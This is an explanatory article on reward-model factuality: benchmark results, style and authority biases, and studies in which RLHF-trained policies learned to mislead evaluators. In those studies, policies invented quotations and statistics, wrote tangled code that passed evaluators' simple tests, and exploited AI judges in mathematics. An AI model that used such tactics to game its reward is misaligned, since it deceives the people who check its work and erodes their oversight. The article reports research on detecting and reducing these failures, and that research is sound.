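| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | Judge | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct RM | Reward model | 81.3% |
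| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 75.5% |
| Guessing | | 25% |

Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest average across all six areas. These scores predate the strongest models of 2026, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which has results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as not saturated.

Skywork-Reward-V2 failed on 15.4% of the questions, meaning that it scored at least one of the three inaccurate answers above the accurate one. Across all pairs of an accurate and an inaccurate answer, it therefore scored the inaccurate one higher in between about 5% (if only one outscored the accurate answer in each failure) and 15.4% (if all three did). This is far below the rates on the hardest misconceptions, as one would expect when nobody has searched thousands of drafts for the most persuasive falsehood.

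#### Natural and planted errors

Even this lower rate may be too optimistic. Malik and colleagues built versions of the test with only natural errors, only planted errors, and a mixture. Natural errors were the hardest for reward models to detect. The team chose a mixture, with planted errors in about 56% of the sets, because using only natural errors would have left fewer questions.

Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.6% overall. If it answered every question with a planted error correctly, it scored about 65% on those with natural errors. It probably made some mistakes on the planted errors, so its real score on natural errors is probably higher, but the paper's main results do not separate the two.

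Planted errors can be obvious even when the instructions call for subtle ones. One wrong answer about cricket includes a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Natural errors are more likely to be ones that a language model has learned, and developers build reward models from similar language models, which may have learned the same errors. A policy also makes mostly natural errors during training, so the harder version of the test, which uses natural errors, is closer to how reward models are used in training.

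The test is also most likely to mislabel or leave out the most convincing falsehoods. If GPT-4o and Claude both rated a false answer accurate, the benchmark would label it accurate. If only one did, the researchers would probably have discarded the set.

#### What improves the factuality score

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models. With the same training data, one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 74.3% on factuality, and one built on the 70B version scored 81.3%. A plausible reason is that larger models have usually learned more facts.

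The choice of preference data made a larger difference. Among the reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best one trained only on the Tulu dataset scored 75.4%, compared with 62.5% for the best one trained only on the Skywork dataset. But the Skywork model had a slightly higher average across all six areas (70.5% compared with 69.4%), largely because it was much better at recognising on-topic answers. A developer who chooses a reward model by its average score could therefore pick one that is worse at spotting factual errors.

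Factuality scores also helped predict performance on other tasks. The team had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Of the benchmark's six areas, factuality correlated most strongly with the quality of the chosen answers.

### Style against correctness

Unlike RewardBench 2, the earlier benchmark RM-Bench controls how polished its true and false answers are. It covers chat, coding, mathematics and safety, and presents each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one shows how much the scores depend on style.

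Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B and measured how often it scored the correct answer higher:

| Which answer had the more elaborate style? | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 87.6% |
| Neither | 70.6% |
| The incorrect answer | 42.4% |

The reward model scored the wrong answer above the correct one in 29% of pairs when both answers had the same style, and in 58% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. The benchmark reuses the same underlying answers, so the increase comes mainly from length and formatting.

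Other reward models struggle similarly when style favours the wrong answer. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested five on these pairs and found accuracies from 44.6% to 60.0%, averaging 52.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The same models averaged 33% on a test the team built from people's votes between chatbot answers, again choosing cases where style favoured the less popular answer. This test counts the answer people voted for as correct, so it is weak evidence of how often the models prefer a false answer to a true one.

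#### Mistakes in the answer keys

Some of these apparent failures may be mistakes in the benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) analysed the answers of 114 models to nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, including RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. It looked for items on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to choose the official answer, a sign that the official answer is wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, according to GPT-5.4's summary of verdicts from several strong models. One official answer about business etiquette in Japan was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

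RM-Bench's use of style often caused problems. When the benchmark pairs a shortened correct answer with a detailed one that has a small flaw, the detailed answer may be more useful. A reward model that scores the detailed answer higher loses a point, even if its score correctly reflects usefulness.

Land and Bikel also found a reason to doubt the leading score on RewardBench 2, which belongs to Skywork-Reward-V2. On preference items they had identified as mislabelled, the model's choices matched the wrong label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its 40 million training pairs may have included some of the benchmark material, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. The data don't show which explanation is right, but in either case its 84.6% on factuality may overstate how well it would do on new questions.

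#### Does polish reverse a correct judgement?

A reward model may prefer a polished wrong answer because it is biased toward the polish or because it can't identify the correct answer. To separate these causes, researchers can check whether the model ranked the answers correctly before anyone added the polish. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, using pairs of answers that people had already compared. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to add a feature, such as assertive wording, to the worse answer and remove it from the better one, then used a stronger Gemini model to check that the better answer was still better. Except when testing length, they excluded pairs in which one answer was more than twice as long as the other.

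The table gives the share of originally correct judgements that the rewriting reversed, across seven reward models.

| Feature given to the worse answer | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and appeals to authority | 3.5% | 6.6% | 12.4% |
| Assertive wording | 6.3% | 20.6% | 28.1% |
| Specific figures and technical terms | 7.8% | 18.3% | 38.2% |
| Greater length | 12.5% | 22.2% | 38.2% |
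| Attractive formatting | 20.4% | 38.4% | 50.2% |

These reversals are good evidence of bias, since each reward model had ranked the plainer versions correctly. They are weaker evidence that reward models score false answers above true ones, because the worse answer in a pair may be less helpful without being false. Removing assertive wording from the better answer could also by itself lower that answer's score.

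The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models in the study were the least affected by assertive wording, at 6.3% and 7.0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' larger and better-filtered training data. High accuracy on the original pairs did not guarantee robustness. One reward model matched the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 at 83% accuracy but reversed its correct judgements about twice as often across all the biases tested.

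Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested language-model judges on TruthfulQA answers that were definitely true or false. In one test, they added invented citations to the false answers and left the true ones plain. In another, they made the false answers confident and the true ones hesitant. The rates may not apply to trained reward models, which they did not test.

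| Judge | Chose truth over invented citations | Chose truth over confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% |

Invented citations did much more damage than confident wording here, but less than confident wording in Zhou and colleagues' study. This may be because each TruthfulQA question concerns a single disputed fact, and a citation seems to provide evidence for that fact. In a longer answer with several faults, a citation may support only one point.

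Adding a warning about authority bias to the instructions raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy against invented citations from 78.8% to 90.6%. Like the added exchange in the misconceptions test, the warning supplied no facts about the questions, so at least some of the original errors came from not using information the model already had.

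## Does training against such a reward teach a model to mislead?

Training against such a reward can teach a model to mislead, at least when the scorer has no good way to check an answer. Wen and colleagues trained small language models on rewards that imitate human judgement, and people then accepted many more of the models' wrong answers. A later check of their code found a serious flaw in the reading-comprehension experiments. The scorer never received the text that the questions were about, and the policy received very little of it, so the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF is uncertain. Newer experiments found a similar effect when AI judges scored answers to mathematics problems, with no text missing.

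### Two tasks and three rewards

Most earlier studies of misleading models produced the behaviour on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive, as in the misconceptions test. Wen and colleagues call this I-Sophistry (I for intended). In a paper published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, they tested whether U-Sophistry (U for unintended) would appear under standard training.

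The researchers chose two tasks with known right answers. The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, they kept only the correct choice and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

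Both policies had about 7 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on 531 example arguments for the reading task, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B on 2,148 example programs for the programming task. They then trained each policy by reinforcement learning, using three different rewards:

- The task-specific reading reward came from a model fitted to 8,525 human verdicts on answers and their supporting arguments. The people who gave those verdicts had no time limit.
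- The general reading reward came from a model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question and choose the better of two models' answers.
- The programming reward was a simple rule that gave a program 1 point if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise.

The programming rule imitates how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's scores correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

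To measure approval, the team recruited 35 native English speakers as readers through the freelance marketplace Upwork, and 10 students with Python experience as programmers. The readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The team had dismissed another 10 readers and 10 programmers after a trial round, including readers who simply agreed with the model. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. A programmer earned between $1 and $9, depending on accuracy and stated confidence. No one knew whether an answer came from the policy before or after RLHF.

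Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage. In three minutes, they can search it for a relevant paragraph but not read it all.

### Approval rose and correctness did not

The table shows how training changed results on 250 questions per task. The false positive rate covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
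|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts by evaluators | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reading reward and barely changed in the other two experiments. After training with the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more than half the time.

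The false positive rates rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. Gizmodo reported the reading result as people being "24 percent more likely" to approve a wrong answer, but a rise from 41.0% to 65.1% makes approval 59% more likely.

Each rate is based on about 100 questions, so sampling error could move each rise by roughly 14 points in either direction. The team also counted "unsure" as a rejection, so some of the new false positives may reflect a shift from "unsure" to "probably right". But on the reading task, evaluators also reported complete certainty in more wrong answers than before.

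Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes on the trained policy's answers, so a few gullible evaluators would not explain the results. Laziness would not explain them either, because readers used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

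The team then repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, made the errors harder to catch. But on the reading task, the reward did not favor good arguments, and the policy's weak arguments often left readers unsure, so some of the improvement there may come from poor persuasion rather than greater honesty.

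### How the trained models misled people

Wen and colleagues used evaluators' explanations of their verdicts to work out what had changed. The reading policy already invented evidence before RLHF, but this evidence was often nonsensical or irrelevant, and it became more convincing after RLHF. In one case the policy defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

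The trained policy also selected real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a reader who looked them up. Before training, it might defend one choice at first and the other by the end, which made the error easier to spot. After training, it argued consistently for one choice, and its faulty reasoning about causes was harder to notice.

Wrong programs instead became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, and in the published examples the trained policy's wrong programs passed all of them. An untrained policy's wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained policy's program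 failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained policy also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The reward had never included the evaluators' own tests, so the policy had learned something from two easy tests that carried over to the simple tests people wrote. The policy need not have modeled the evaluators to do this, because a program tuned to handle simple inputs will tend to pass simple tests, whoever writes them.

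An automatic detector did no better than people. The team adapted a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but it was not much better than guessing on the RLHF-trained policy.

### The missing stories

In a 2026 ICLR Blogposts post, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe problems they found in the code for this experiment. They had planned to build on it, and began by reproducing the training with the general reading reward. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

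This probably happened because the code cut off each story after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can read 4,096 tokens, about eight times as many. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them did not contain enough information to settle the question. On most questions, the policy could therefore only guess and make its guess sound good.

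The reward models had even less information. Both received the question, the two choices and the policy's argument, but none of the story, and the task-specific reward model was also trained without it. A reward model that lacks the story can assess whether an argument is coherent and resembles arguments that people accepted before, but it can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

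Chandna and colleagues say that the paper does not mention these choices. A table in the paper's appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

#### The rerun

Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, so they needed a newer policy that can read much longer texts, Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of justifying its answer afterwards, and they rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

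The starting accuracy of 49% is no better than guessing between two choices. Chandna and colleagues attribute this mostly to limited fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Part of the 23-point gain may therefore come from the policy recovering a reading ability that Llama 3.1 already had. Still, training against a preference-based reward brought that ability out, the opposite of what happened in the original study.

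Because the rerun changed several things at once, the critics also ran an ablation, which removes one change to see what it contributed. They kept the new policy and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and withheld them from the reward model.

| Version | Story | Policy and prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Cut or missing | Old | Reward rises, accuracy slips |
| Ablation | Cut or missing | New | Accuracy stays near chance |
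| Full rerun | Complete | New | Accuracy rises to 72% |

The last two rows differ only in access to the story, so that access accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The first two rows differ in the policy and the prompts, so one of those must explain why accuracy no longer falls, but the critics did not test them separately. The new prompts also describe a tool that marks whether each quotation appears in the story, which would make invented evidence easier to penalise.

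The ablation restored both faults, the missing stories and the shortened ones, and the reward hacking did not return. This result does not support a claim as strong as the one in the post's summary, that the hacking was entirely due to those faults.

The ablation also does not show whether the policy became more misleading. The critics count reward hacking only when accuracy falls, but U-Sophistry can occur while accuracy stays the same. Even if this policy's accuracy stayed near chance, its answers could have become more convincing. Only a new study with human evaluators would show whether they did.

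### The reply and the limits of the critique

The forum version of the post, dated 1 December 2025, includes a reply from the original team. They say they deliberately used flawed rewards to see what happens when supervision is weak. They gave the task-specific reward model no article because a person with a few minutes cannot check every answer against a long text. They still regard the result as unintended, because they did not instruct the policy to deceive or explicitly reward it for deceiving. They add that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

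Their own data lend some support to the argument about weak supervision. Even readers who had the story were wrong roughly 41% to 43% of the time before RLHF, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A scorer without the story is a cruder version of such a reader.

The critics answer that the human judges who supplied the task-specific verdicts had two kinds of help that the reward model lacked. The judges could not read the whole story, but software verified the quotations they saw, and in some settings an opponent argued for the other answer.

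The reply is less convincing about the policy's own input. Limits on what evaluators can check don't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer. A developer who wanted correct answers would supply the text, and a policy that can find the right answer can earn a high score without misleading evaluators. Hiding the text removes that option on most questions. Whatever the team intended, this made the reading experiments a poor model of standard RLHF.

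The programming experiment is less affected. The experiment's code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training, but would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reward also contained real information about correctness, since a program had to run and pass two tests. Its weakness, which the experiment was designed to study, was that two easy tests are a poor substitute for 34.

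The critics also reran training with only one of the two reading rewards, and did not repeat any of the human evaluations. Their budget was small, and each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days. They object to treating this experiment as a measurement of how strong the incentive to mislead is when developers use paid annotators. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates such an incentive, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

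The human measurements are therefore still valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. Evaluators who had the full story accepted 70% of the wrong answers from a policy whose scorer had seen none of it. This is good evidence that persuasion learned against a scorer without the text can work on people who are able to check, but weak evidence about policies whose scorers have the relevant text.

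### Similar results with nothing hidden

Grade-school mathematics offers a cleaner test, because each problem contains everything a judge needs to check the answer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small policies against eight language-model judges, in 12 combinations. The judge received a problem and a solution, with no answer key, and had to answer immediately, yes or no, whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no".

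The table shows the results for the larger policy, which has 1.5 billion parameters, after 150 training steps with three judges from the same family. The last row is a control in which the reward came from the known answers.

| Source of the reward | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter judge | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
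| 7-billion-parameter judge | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Known answers | 61% → 65% | |

Across all 12 combinations, average accuracy never rose by more than about 4 points during training, while acceptance rose wherever Wang recorded it. On a larger test of 500 problems, training on the known answers improved the larger policy by 5.4 points, so it could have learned more than it did from the judges. The smaller policy didn't clearly benefit from the known answers either, so its flat results can't be attributed to the judges.

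Even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted more of the larger policy's wrong answers, rising from 22% before training to 54% late in training. One of these answers correctly calculated that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Such errors are ordinary slips in fluent text, much like the ones people miss when they read in a hurry.

Within each family of judges, the larger judge was fooled less. But size did not reliably predict this across families, because judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three developers differed widely in how much they were fooled. The experiment left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which may have made the judges easier to exploit.

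*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found a wider gap between pass rate and accuracy when a policy was trained against its own judgements. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Models from other developers also accepted wrong answers, and a panel that required three model families to agree still accepted 55% of them, so it is unlikely that the policy had only found a quirk in one judge. However, the policy's reasoning was suppressed, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou points out that this gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so a policy that is usually right has far fewer chances to mislead.

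#### Stronger models improve before they get worse

Results with larger models are more mixed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's 67% and rose to a peak of 72.6%, so the model learned some real mathematics from the flawed reward. After that, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became a worse guide to which answers were correct.

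For comparison, training on known answers reached 77.3%. Adding a critic that argued against each solution raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed high for much longer. The critic needed a strict word limit. Without one, it learned to win by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured, so a critic added to help the judge can also become a source of persuasive text.

Developers could keep the early improvement by stopping training at the peak, if they could see it. They can find it on mathematics problems by comparing answers with a key, but on open-ended questions they usually see only the reward, which keeps rising after the peak.

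### How far this applies to ordinary RLHF

The mathematics experiments did not use human evaluators or trained reward models. They show that training can exploit a judge that could in principle have checked the answer, but they do not measure how many more errors people would miss after a typical round of RLHF.

Studies of language use are closer to ordinary assistants, but they measure misleading language rather than factual errors. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studies four kinds: vague "weasel words", empty rhetoric, unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. It reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a top rating to more than 80%, and that all four kinds became more common. On a test of political neutrality, the increases ranged from about 4% for paltering to almost 10% for weasel words. These figures are not estimates of how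 many extra errors people accept, because an answer can contain more weasel words without being wrong.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested an extreme case, in which policies earned reward only for shifting a receiver's beliefs. After 100 training steps against a stubborn receiver, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The policies invented less when the receiver was neutral. Ordinary preference rewards also give some credit for truth, so this result shows that rewarding persuasion alone can encourage invented claims, but not how strong the effect usually is.

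The problem may almost disappear when a judge can compare an answer with a reference. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports on six AI judges that graded short factual answers by a method adapted from the SimpleQA benchmark, which gives the judge the correct answer. People checked 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it, and no judge had accepted an answer that the people considered wrong. But samples this small could miss a false positive rate of a few percent, and short answers leave little room for persuasion.

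*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking and cost. Correctness is hardest to measure on tasks with no exact check, such as many proofs and open-ended answers. This is a large part of why researchers still don't know how much training against a learned reward model teaches a model to mislead on those tasks.

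## What is a factually augmented reward model, and did the first one work?

A factually augmented reward model receives reference facts along with the question and the answer it scores. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, for a model that answers questions about pictures. Their reward model could compare each answer with human-written captions of the picture, to make invented details easier to detect. Training the question-answering model against this reward model raised its score on a hallucination test, but the share of its answers containing a hallucination did not fall.

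A rater can see within seconds whether a picture shows a cat on a windowsill, but has to look up a fact such as the temperature of Venus. The weak point in this project was the reward model, which the team built from a vision-language model that often misdescribed pictures. In early experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. Sun and colleagues thought that collecting more human comparisons would be expensive and might not fix this, so they gave the reward model written facts instead.

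### Comparisons that put honesty first

The policy came from LLaVA, an open model that joins an image encoder to a language model. LLaVA had been trained on conversations that a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote from annotations of pictures, so some conversations describe things that are not in the pictures. The team first fine-tuned LLaVA on a mixture that included about 122,000 examples based on human annotations. The resulting model wrote pairs of answers for 10,000 conversations about pictures, and crowdworkers compared each pair, at a total cost of about $3,000.

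Crowdworkers first had to say which answer contained fewer hallucinations, and they chose the more helpful one only if the answers tied. A vivid answer with an invented detail should therefore lose to a dull but accurate one, which ordinary instructions to pick the better answer do not guarantee. However, one of the three worked examples in the guidance is inconsistent. According to its explanation, the first answer misplaces a cat's paws and the second is accurate, but the first is labeled as having fewer hallucinations.

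### How captions change the score

The plain and augmented reward models learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their input. Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog asleep on a red sofa, and the user asks what is happening.

| Part of the input | Plain reward model | Augmented reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph | Yes | Yes |
| Five captions, such as "A dog naps on a red couch" | No | Yes |
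| The user's question | Yes | Yes |
| The policy's answer | Yes | Yes |

The captions came from COCO, a public collection of photographs with descriptions written by people. For each question from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset that requires general knowledge, the team instead used three written explanations of why the right answer was correct.

Suppose the policy drafts two answers. One is "A brown dog is asleep on a red sofa." The other adds "while a grey cat watches from the windowsill." There is no cat, but the plain reward model has to detect that from the photograph. If it mistakes a folded blanket for a cat, it might score the longer answer 1.9 and the shorter one 1.4, and training would encourage the policy to mention cats.

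The augmented reward model also receives five captions that mention a dog and no cat. If it has learned that answers with unsupported details tend to lose comparisons, it might score the longer answer at 0.6 and still give the shorter one 1.4. Adding the invented cat then lowers the policy's reward by 0.8 points, so training makes such additions less likely.

The reward model is not guaranteed to learn this. The captions are extra text in its input, and no separate program compares the answer with them. The reward model uses them only as far as they help it predict the crowdworkers' choices, so the team supplied them during its training as well as when it scored the policy's answers.

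The captions also leave out most of what is in a picture. If the longer answer had mentioned a real blue mug on a side table, the captions would not have supported that either. The reward model would have to rely on the photograph to avoid penalising a true detail.

### Rules for correct choices and length

Sun and colleagues added two fixed rules to the learned score. The first, which they call a correctness penalty, actually gave 2 points to a correct choice and none to a wrong one. It applied to training questions with a known answer, about 22,000 of the 72,000 prompts.

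The second rule adjusted the reward for length, because RLHF tends to make answers longer and longer descriptions of pictures tend to contain more hallucinations. The adjustment was:

c × (tokens in the answer / 896)

The value of c was −10 for general questions and −40 for requests to describe a picture in detail. A 200-token answer lost about 2.2 points on a general question and 8.9 on a description. For complex reasoning questions, c was +2.5, so the rule rewarded longer answers. An answer that stopped before it was finished lost another 8 points.

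### What the comparison found

The team compared four versions of the policy with 7 billion parameters, using four tests:

- LLaVA-Bench measures general quality. GPT-4 rates the policy's answer and an answer by a text-only GPT-4, and the score is the first rating as a percentage of the second.
- MMHal-Bench measures hallucination on 96 open-ended questions. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6, and higher is better.
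- POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Its F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model recognises.
- MMBench gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about pictures.

| Version | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | None | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
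| Plain RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 50.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 48.9 |
| Augmented RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 | 51.4 |

Most of the improvement in general quality came from using a larger reward model. Plain RLHF with that reward model raised LLaVA-Bench by 7.1 points but left the hallucination score unchanged. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy earning reward with longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The version that added the facts and the two rules raised general quality by only another 0.7 points, but no other version improved the hallucination score.

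The F1 score on POPE seems to have fallen because the augmented policy said "yes" less often, to 41.8% of the questions compared with 47.1% before RLHF. Its accuracy, averaged over the benchmark's three sets of questions, barely changed (83.1% to 82.9%). The policy wrongly reported fewer absent objects but missed more that were present, and F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers.

### Did hallucinations become less common?

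An answer can gain points on MMHal-Bench by being more informative, without becoming more truthful. GPT-4 gives an answer that contains a hallucination between 0 points, if it is uninformative, and 2, if it is very informative. An answer without hallucinations gets between 3 and 6, also depending on how informative it is.

The full results separate the average score from the share of answers with a hallucination:

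| Policy | Average score | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, before RLHF → after augmented RLHF | 1.76 → 2.05 | 67% → 68% |
| 13B, before RLHF → after augmented RLHF | 2.43 → 2.53 | 55% → 57% |

On the 96 questions, the smaller policy gave about one more answer containing hallucinations, and the larger one gave about two more. The higher averages must therefore come entirely from GPT-4 rating the answers as more informative.

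The facts and rules may still have prevented a rise in hallucinations. Plain RLHF made answers longer but left the score at 1.8. If the longer answers were also more informative, more of them must have contained hallucinations for the average to stay the same. Sun and colleagues don't report a hallucination rate for that version, so this is a guess.

The gain of 0.3 points is also small for such a short test. The paper gives two scores for the original 7B LLaVA, 1.3 in the comparison of training methods and 1.55 in the full results, without explaining the difference. That 0.25-point gap is nearly as large as the gain from augmented RLHF.

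Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well. On their scale, a model that answered every question with "I can't tell from the picture" would average 3.0, higher than any model in their paper. The trained policies' answers became more informative, so evasion probably doesn't explain the gain. But because evasive answers can score well, the benchmark is a poor guide on its own, and the team recommends using it alongside LLaVA-Bench.

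The advertised 60% improvement is over unspecified "other baselines". The larger policy's score of 2.53 is 63% above that of the original 7B LLaVA, 18% above that of the best model from another team, InstructBLIP 13B, and only 4% above that of the same policy before RLHF. LLaVA was also at a disadvantage because the team had designed the questions to make the 13B version of LLaVA hallucinate.

#### Can GPT-4 grade these answers?

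GPT-4 graded the answers without seeing the pictures. It received a list of objects in each picture and a human-written answer, so it had much the same limitation as a reward model that relied only on captions. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 94% of the time on whether answers from two models contained a hallucination.

Later checks were less favourable. *RLHF-V* (2023), which describes a rival training method, reports that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the written annotations were incomplete. The paper therefore used human evaluators, who found hallucinations in 65.6% of the answers from Sun and colleagues' model. GPT-4 had found them in 57% of the larger policy's answers. The human evaluators found hallucinations in 70.8% of the original LLaVA's answers and 52.1% of those from its successor, LLaVA 1.5.

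The same evaluation gives a more encouraging result for detailed descriptions of COCO photographs. Sun and colleagues' model mentioned a non-existent object in 38.1% of its descriptions, compared with 63.0% for the original LLaVA. But the comparison leaves out the model from just before RLHF, so better fine-tuning data may explain much of the improvement. The length rule, which was strictest for descriptions, may also have helped, because a shorter description has less room for invented objects.

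Yan, Zhang and colleagues tested MMHal-Bench itself in *Measuring the Measurers* (2024), using the newer GPT-4o as the grader. Scores from two runs on the same models correlated at 0.88, and the automatic scores correlated at 0.75 with human judgements. Of the questions they sampled and reviewed by hand, 79% were valid. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) still uses all 96 of the benchmark's questions and again relies on a grader that sees only text.

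### Do the captions deserve the credit?

Even if the 0.3-point gain is real, the comparison doesn't show that the captions caused it. Unlike plain RLHF, the augmented version had captions and rationales, a reward for correct choices, and a length rule. Sun and colleagues did not test any of these separately.

The length rule is a serious rival explanation, because it directly discourages the long answers that the researchers blame for plain RLHF's failure to improve. The reward for correct choices probably explains much of the recovery on MMBench, from 48.9 to 51.4, since the policy was trained with that reward on multiple-choice questions.

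A more direct test would measure how often each reward model scores the less hallucinated answer higher, with and without captions. The paper reports no such figures. In one experiment, however, the team used the augmented reward model to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's training data, then fine-tuned a model on the rest. The hallucination score hardly changed. Sun and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have been too weak, or that cleaner examples are not enough and a model needs to be penalised for its own hallucinations.

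This kind of uncertainty was common in early work on image models. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* that projects often introduced a new dataset while also using a different training method and starting model, which made it hard to tell what had produced the improvement.

### What later image models show about reference facts

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a reference. Its developers trained a 32-billion-parameter captioning model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. In one version, the judge scored each caption from 0 to 10 after seeing only the picture. In another, it also saw a reference caption. Both versions used the same starting model, training pictures and training method.

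Both versions quickly reduced hallucinations, but largely by producing shorter captions that left out more facts. The omissions were worse without the reference, but including it did not remove the incentive to leave facts out. Sun and colleagues' plain reward model, by contrast, encouraged longer answers. *CapRL* (2025) notes that policies can exploit vision-language judges with either overlong or very short captions.

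The developers then made the judge list specific differences between the policy's caption and the reference, and check each one against the picture. If the captions disagree about the colour of a sofa, the judge decides which is right and how serious the mistake is. One version of the reward is:

R = ½ − ½ × (E_policy − E_reference) / (W × D)

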